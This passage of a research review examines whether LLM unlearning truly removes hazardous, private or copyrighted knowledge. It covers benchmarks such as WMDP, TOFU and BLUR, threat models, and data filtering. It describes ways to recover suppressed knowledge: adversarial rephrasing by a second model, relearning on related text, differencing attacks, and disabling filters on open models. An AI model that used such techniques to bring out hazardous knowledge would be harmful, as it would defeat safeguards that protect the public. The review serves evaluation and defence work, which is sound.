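Thaker, Maurya and colleagues considered a good guardrail score legitimate. If users can only send questions to a model and read its replies, blocking an answer may protect the information as well as fine-tuning does. But they were concerned that most benchmarks test only outputs, so a developer gets as much credit for blocking a question as for removing the knowledge behind it. They asked for measures that could distinguish the two, for example by examining the weights.

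ECO is a worse case, because its high WMDP score depended on how the test worded its prompts. ECO's developers trained their classifier on WMDP's test questions rather than on the articles meant for unlearning. The testing software began each prompt with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" followed by the subject. Subjects in the retain set generally had "college" in their names and the hazardous ones did not, so the classifier could sort the questions perfectly from the opening phrase alone. When Thaker, Hu and colleagues removed that phrase, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 37%, worse than a coin toss.

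Classifiers can still be useful for the job. The group trained one on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, and it lowered accuracy on biology to 31.7%, about the same as RMU. It was much less effective on cybersecurity, where accuracy was 39.8%. It also needed a sample of the test questions, because a classifier trained on WMDP's articles performed no better than chance.

Changing the question format can also reveal knowledge that a benchmark score missed. The position paper cites Lynch and colleagues, who found that a model trained to forget Harry Potter through sentence completions still answered multiple-choice questions about the books. But *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice scores may not reflect what a model writes when it answers freely. They can even miss that a model still knows which option is right. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*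 (2026), a Chinese news report on research by Anthropic, 14 of 23 unlearned models still rated the right answer most probable on most of the WMDP cybersecurity questions they had previously got right.

### BLUR

In June 2025, Smith's group released BLUR, a benchmark in which the forget and retain material overlap. It extends TOFU, WMDP, Who's Harry Potter and RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. Hu, Kale and colleagues motivate it with the question of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also serve as a biological weapon, so it isn't clear whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) also point out that a supposedly forgotten fact may persist because a model can recover it from related information.

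Most of BLUR's combined questions are cruder than the Botox example. They join a forget question to an unrelated retain question, as in the earlier TOFU test. To score the retain half, Hu, Kale and colleagues take the original model's answer to the retain question alone, $a$, and the unlearned model's answer, $b$, and compute

$$\frac{\mathrm{len}(\mathrm{LCS}(a,b))}{\mathrm{len}(a)},$$

where LCS is the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model reproduced everything in the original answer.

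On the Harry Potter benchmark, a model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 0.31 when given the retain question alone and 0.14 when the question was paired with one about Harry Potter. Scores fell by more than half for all five methods on Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU. The drop was smaller on TOFU, where gradient ascent's score barely changed (0.32 to 0.31), much as in the position paper.

These drops are harder to interpret than the SARS-CoV-2 result, because BLUR gives no such score for the original model on combined questions. Some of the fall would probably occur without any unlearning. In one example, the original model states Euler's theorem one way when asked about it alone and quite differently when a question about cloning comes first. BLUR also reports perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, and this suggests that unlearning makes the effect of combining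 questions much worse. On WMDP, combining the questions raises the original model's perplexity from 1.4 to 2.1, and raises that of the model unlearned with gradient ascent from 108 to 574. But text with a perplexity of 108 is already close to gibberish, so the unlearned model was working poorly even on separate questions.

Gradient ascent's scores on Harry Potter show a similar problem. After gradient ascent, the model's answers about the books overlapped with the original model's by 0.29, barely less than the 0.31 for other fiction. By this measure, the method changed the model's answers about fiction in general, and little of the change was specific to Harry Potter.

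BLUR also has 50 questions that cannot be split in two, such as how the Weasley twins resemble Merry and Pippin from *The Lord of the Rings*. An automated judge rated the answers from 1 to 5 on whether they kept correct information about Tolkien's books. For every method, more than 80% of answers scored below 3. Hu, Kale and colleagues admit that nobody has settled what counts as a good answer from a model that is supposed to know only one of the two series.

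The newer methods had no clear advantage. On the combined Harry Potter questions, gradient ascent scored 0.14, NPO 0.15 and SCRUB 0.10. (SCRUB trains a model to imitate the original on retained data and diverge from it on the forget data.) On WMDP, SCRUB did best and the other two were level. Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that simple methods often match or beat more recent ones. That is fair for retained knowledge, but NPO suppressed more of the forget material than gradient ascent did on WMDP and RWKU.

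In BLUR's version of the inserted-word test, Hu, Kale and colleagues replaced one wrong exam option with a term drawn at random from a list of words common in the unlearned text. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while SCRUB's went from 59.6% to 60.2%, and gradient ascent and NPO also held steady. They attribute the steady scores to these methods making hazardous terms improbable, which helps the model rule them out as answers. The collapse in the SARS-CoV-2 experiment therefore seems to be a weakness of RMU and its variant rather than of unlearning in general.

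The benchmark also standardises the group's relearning test, with three types of relearning text. For Harry Potter, the closely related text describes Harry without answering the test questions, the broadly related text is about wizards and magic, and the unrelated text is Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. The table shows how much a model's answers to forget questions, after unlearning by gradient ascent, overlapped with the original model's answers.

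| Benchmark | Before relearning | Unrelated text | Broadly related | Closely related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| RWKU | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Relearning on closely related text usually raised scores the most. The exception was NPO on RWKU, where text about popular car brands (0.26) did slightly better than text about films and celebrities (0.25). According to the paper, relearning improved the score in every case, but on RWKU the filler text lowered it for all three methods. Recovered fluency also raises these scores, which is the most likely reason Latin filler helped on WMDP. The unequal training that Yoon and colleagues objected to may explain part of the ranking.

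### Near-perfect scores and high recovery

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, found an even wider gap between scores and recoverability. Microsoft Research publicised it on 30 November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The researchers applied four fine-tuning methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned TOFU, then measured forget quality. This is TOFU's statistical comparison with a model that never saw the forget set, on a scale where 1 is best. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, scored 0.999, and the other three methods scored between 0.765 and 0.919.

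They then asked the models the same questions in different forms designed to draw out the answers. On average, the attempts succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. The rate for SimNPO was 74.7%. Recovery was lowest with multiple-choice questions, the format WMDP uses.

The threat model is tougher than in the position paper because a second language model kept revising the prompts that failed. Plain translations of the questions into seven languages revealed the answers only 2.95% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues measured leakage differently in that test, so the two rates are hard to compare.

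The study covers only 40 questions about two invented authors and uses an automated judge to identify leaks. A person who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. If this error is common, even a model never trained on the authors would appear to leak something. Gupta and colleagues compare the recovery rates with the model before unlearning, but they would need the rate for a model never trained on the authors to tell how much of the 72.8% is real knowledge.

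The near-perfect forget quality is also less impressive than it looks. The score is the p-value of a test for differences between two models, so a high value means the test found no difference. With 40 questions, the test could easily miss a real difference.

Feng and colleagues found that the verdict on an unlearning method can vary greatly with the task used to test it, which is a problem for the critics as well. They criticise multiple-choice accuracy in particular for relying on spurious correlations. RMU's results in BLUR fit that pattern, since it had the best exam score of any method before the extra words were inserted and the worst afterwards. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, as of July 2026 TOFU, WMDP and RWKU still relied on fixed prompts, and researchers had no standard test for reliably distinguishing suppression from forgetting.

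## What she recommends for safety, privacy and copyright

Better benchmarks would solve only part of the problem. In the 2024 position paper, Thaker, Hu and colleagues warn that patching one flaw after another leads to the cat-and-mouse game familiar from computer security. They recommend some changes to testing, but conclude that privacy needs formal guarantees, which testing cannot provide. All six authors make these recommendations, while the wider call for safety by design is Smith's own, from her 2024 talk.

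### Tests that are harder to game

Thaker, Hu and colleagues want benchmarks to use several question formats and to hold back some questions in formats that developers haven't seen. Building a good filter is hard without looking at the questions it has to catch, so developers who can see every question will tend to fit the filter to those questions. But held-out questions help only if researchers use them. The safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF comes with a separate test set, yet some papers claimed success after training and testing on the same questions.

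They also want benchmarks to specify the data that a model should forget. TOFU lists the exact training examples, WMDP supplies documents that may or may not have been in the training data, and RWKU gives only the names of famous people. RWKU requires a model to forget a person but keep closely related facts, and its baseline methods couldn't do both. Perhaps no method could, since nobody knows how much the related facts depend on the forgotten ones.

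Their solution is to focus on data that a model learned in fine-tuning, because it is practical to retrain the model without that data and compare the results. But Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such data is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so a method could pass these tests and still fail to remove hazardous biology knowledge.

Smith also recommends membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Many researchers consider it too computationally demanding for language models because it can require retraining. Thaker, Hu and colleagues reply that it is feasible for fine-tuning data, and that newer statistical techniques reduce the computation needed.

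A later experiment shows why it is worth doing. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a model forget four books. Its word-for-word overlap with the books fell to 0.15, slightly below the 0.17 of a model trained without them. But a membership test could still detect that the model had trained on the books. The unlearned model scored 1.00 on the test, the same as before unlearning, while the model trained without the books scored 0.45.

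The position paper proposes using "censorship" or "alignment" instead of "unlearning" for methods that block a topic, so that readers can tell which problem a method solves. Smith's group has not kept to this usage, but the distinction is still useful because unlearning certain records has a clear target, a model retrained without them, and blocking a topic has no equivalent.

### The four parts of a threat model

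Most unlearning papers don't say what kind of attacker they have in mind. Some researchers therefore recommend running every known attack on every method, including attacks that a method was never meant to resist. Thaker, Hu and colleagues think this makes comparisons unfair, since a defence against engineered gibberish may reasonably cost more in usefulness than one against curious users. They suggest that a threat model specify four things:

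- **The questions asked.** People may ask ordinary questions, search for the most revealing question in normal language, or feed the model corrupted text.
- **Access to weights.** An attacker may be able to download the model and train it further, or only send it questions.
- **What the interface reveals.** Some interfaces return a score for every possible next token, which gives away more than the reply alone. Some also limit the number of questions.
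- **Access to earlier versions.** Someone with a copy from before the deletion can compare the two models and work out what the developer removed. This is a differencing attack.

The table fills these in for two illustrative claims.

| Part | Open-weight model said to lack hazardous biology | Hosted model after a deletion request |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | Anything, including engineered text | Persistent questions in normal language |
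| Access to weights | Full, with unlimited fine-tuning | None, if the company sells no fine-tuning |
| What the interface reveals | Everything, since the attacker runs the model | Text only, with a limit on questions |
| Earlier versions | Every version ever published | None, though users may have saved old answers |

The open-weight claim has to hold under the hardest setting in every row. If the developer has already published a version with the knowledge intact, unlearning it in the next version achieves very little, because attackers can use the old one.

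The company hosting the model can control most of its column, so a filter might well keep the person's data from other users. But the company still has the weights. If the person also wanted the data removed from the company's systems, a threat model about outside attackers doesn't cover the request.

### What would count as success

For hazardous knowledge, the aim is a model that gives an attacker no real help beyond what is available elsewhere, regardless of which documents the knowledge came from. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may combine harmless pieces of information into something harmful, and that removing those pieces could damage beneficial uses. An open-weight model would have to pass well-controlled relearning tests. Suppression may be enough for a hosted model, because the developer can watch for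 misuse and update the filter.

Privacy requires more, because a person may object to what the model was trained on as well as to what it reveals. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought researchers and data protection regulators together in July 2025 to discuss such cases. In their summary of the meeting, *Technologist Roundtable* (2025), Stacey Gray and Marlene Smith write that a developer who wants to remove facts about a person should check for the facts themselves, not only the original wording. This is difficult because an address can be written in many ways, and a model can infer facts that no document states. If one text places Lucy at John's house on Saturday and another places the house in Washington, deleting every sentence about Lucy in Washington would still leave her whereabouts easy to work out.

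It is also unclear how a model should respond to questions about someone whose data it has unlearned. A refusal can reveal that there was data to delete. An invented answer is closer to what a model retrained without the data would give, but it may be a false statement about a real person.

The case for suppression is strongest in copyright. If the concern is that a model reproduces a novel, the developer needs to show that the model no longer outputs long passages, though it can still summarise the plot. An output filter can block those passages without changing the weights. Retraining may work less well than filtering, since a model trained only on uncopyrighted images can still produce a copyrighted character. But filtering doesn't address a publisher's objection to the use of the book in training.

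According to Gray and Marlene Smith, the experts at the meeting agreed that developers were mostly using suppression filters and that no developers routinely used exact or approximate unlearning. At least one expert objected that people can jailbreak filters, and that the information a model stores matters regardless of what it usually outputs.

### Guarantees and what they cost

Exact unlearning avoids the measurement problem, and Thaker, Hu and colleagues suggest treating it partly as an engineering problem of storing and retraining parts of a model efficiently. Developers could also save up deletion requests and handle them at the next scheduled retraining. An expert at the Future of Privacy Forum meeting doubted this would work, because companies may increasingly update an existing base model instead of training a new one.

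Thaker, Hu and colleagues also recommend "privacy by construction", chiefly through differential privacy. They argue that nobody would ask to have web data removed if it were as public as developers assume. Deletion can also reduce the privacy of people who didn't request it. They cite Carlini and colleagues, who found that removing the most exposed records leaves others more exposed.

Differential privacy limits each record's influence during training, before anyone asks for its deletion. In its simplest form, it ensures that removing any one record changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the trained model is almost indistinguishable from one trained without the record, so there is little to unlearn.

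The guarantee weakens quickly when many people ask for deletion. For $k$ records, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor is 1.11 for one record and about 22,000 for a hundred. To keep it at 1.11 for a hundred records, the developer would need $\varepsilon=0.001$, which in the standard methods means adding about a hundred times as much noise. Thaker, Hu and colleagues warn that providing this "group privacy" can seriously damage performance. The same scaling makes differential privacy a poor tool against hazardous knowledge, which a model may have learned from thousands of documents.

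They therefore want formal definitions of unlearning that are less demanding than differential privacy but still meaningful. One candidate is the mutual information between the deleted data and the model, the kind of measure that Deeb and Roger could only approximate.

### When developers may not hold the data

The July 2026 paper with Thorn covers a case where even the improved tests are mostly unavailable. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues focus on US law. AI developers generally may not possess child sexual abuse material, train on it or generate it, but they can search their datasets for known images by comparing hashes, or digital fingerprints. Reporting hotlines may hold the material and train detection systems on it, but they may not generate it, so they can't test an image generator directly. Law enforcement may do all of this but often lacks the money or expertise.

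These restrictions rule out much of the standard approach to unlearning. A developer can't assemble a forget set or prompt the model to check whether it has forgotten. Methods that make a model resist harmful fine-tuning often require training on the task they are meant to block. Human testing also carries a risk of trauma. Kale and colleagues consider the restrictions necessary and want safety methods that work within them.

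They ran their main experiment on a harmless substitute. They trained small image generators on celebrity portraits: 4,000 photos of blonde people without glasses, plus a varying number of photos of people with glasses and other hair colours. No training photo showed a blonde person with glasses. With 750 photos of people with glasses, about 0.1% of the generated images showed a blonde person wearing them. That rose to 1.5% with 1,000 such photos.

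Deliberate steering worked much better. In a version with black hair, they had the model begin each image under one label and finish it under the other. It produced the combination 9% of the time after 64 photos of glasses, and 27% after 250. The change of hair colour may account for some of the difference, but these numbers are more relevant because an offender would steer the model.

The result has a direct bearing on exact unlearning. Let $H$ be the photos with the chosen hair colour and $G$ the photos with glasses. If the full dataset is $D=H\cup G$ and the forget data is the overlap, $D_u=H\cap G$, then

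$$D\setminus D_u=(H\setminus G)\cup(G\setminus H).$$

The right-hand side describes the photos that Kale and colleagues trained on, so their model is what a developer would get by perfectly unlearning every combined photo. It can still generate the combination. A model could likewise combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography even after a developer had removed every abusive image.

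This exposes a problem in the paper's own section on unlearning, where Kale and colleagues ask how to erase "the concept of CSAM" and call for exact unlearning of the images. Exact unlearning would ensure that a victim's images no longer influence the model, which is worth doing for its own sake, but it would not erase the concept. Kale and colleagues mention in the same passage that a model can reach the concept by combining others. The 2024 distinction between removing data and suppressing a topic would have made clear that these are separate goals.

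Removing adult material before training is more promising, because the model then lacks one of the two ingredients, but the removal has to be thorough. Kale and colleagues cite a study by Cretu and colleagues, which also used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. The models in that study could still generate children wearing glasses after the researchers had removed 94% of the images of children.

The sections on deployment and maintenance give little reason to expect that an open model can be fixed after release. Developers cannot moderate what people generate on their own computers, and users can disable safety filters or reverse protective fine-tuning. Some methods erase a concept using only a text description, so they don't require illegal images, but adversarial prompts can bring the concept back. Platforms that host models mostly wait for someone to report a harmful one. They can block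 known files by their hashes, but a small change to a file prevents an exact match.

Even a perfect erasure method would not change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Kale and colleagues say most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, so developers would need to apply the method before release. Kale and colleagues suggest looking for the neurons that let a model combine children with adult content and weakening them, and developing audits that don't generate an image. Nobody had yet used this kind of analysis to audit models for the ability to produce abuse material.

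### Filtering the training data

Kale and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering training data reduced harmful capabilities. The *DETER* experiment with medical text also suggests that filtering can do this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, is a much larger test, and its results are less encouraging.

Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking as training continued. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that the company traced this to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both but kept general coding tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and counted how often it wrote a working exploit within three attempts.

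A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A model that succeeds four times out of five can still do a lot of damage, even though filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

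This is only a partial test of safety by design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with more post-training, so the company was filtering the later training of a model that could already solve a third of the tasks. Hacking also relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Specialist facts about pathogens may be easier to filter out because fewer useful abilities depend on them.

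Moonshot had the modest goal of not releasing open weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro did not set a new high even among open models. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Stricter filtering would also remove some of that benefit.

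### The case for continuing with unlearning

Filtering can't deal with a deletion request that arrives after training, or with illegal images that a developer's filters missed. Retraining may cost too much in both cases, which is a good reason to keep working on cheaper methods.

Rezaei and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, presented one at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Developers routinely save checkpoints, copies of a model at different stages of training. Model State Arithmetic (MSA) starts from a checkpoint with weights $\theta_0$, saved before the model saw the unwanted data. The developer fine-tunes this copy on that data to get $\theta_1$, then subtracts the change from the final model $\theta_D$:

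$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}}=\theta_D-\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. Earlier methods computed a similar difference from the final model. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this works less well because the final model already knows the material, so training on it again gives a poor estimate of what it originally taught the model.

They tested MSA on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closest to the true answer, the answer of a model trained without the forgotten authors, or one of several wrong answers.

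| Method | Avoids the true answer | Matches the retrained model | Keeps other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA, checkpoint just before the data | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| MSA, very early checkpoint | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

RMU looks best if the goal is only to hide the answers, but it often refuses to answer and so behaves very differently from a retrained model. MSA comes closer to what a deletion request requires, though it matches the retrained model less than half the time. That figure may slightly understate MSA's performance, because two retrained models could also invent different answers about an author neither had seen.

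MSA did especially well at undoing misinformation. False documents had lowered a Llama model's accuracy on questions about well-known people and other subjects from 64.8% to 44.3%. MSA brought it back to 64.0%, while the best competing method reached 49.2%.

The University of Maryland's announcement, *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*, is only partly right that the method is still effective with checkpoints from very early in training. It was effective in the misinformation test, but on TOFU the model lost a good deal of what it should have kept when the method used the early checkpoint.

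MSA is an approximate method and does not guarantee removal. The developer needs both the unwanted data and a checkpoint from before the model was trained on it. Rezaei and colleagues designed MSA to remove specific data, not whole topics, so it is better suited to privacy and copyright than to hazardous knowledge.

Checkpoints can also reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning. A developer can go back to the last one saved before training on the unwanted data and redo only the training after that point. Gray and Marlene Smith report a suggestion to train a base model on safe data first and add the data most likely to need deletion at the end, which would make this easier still.
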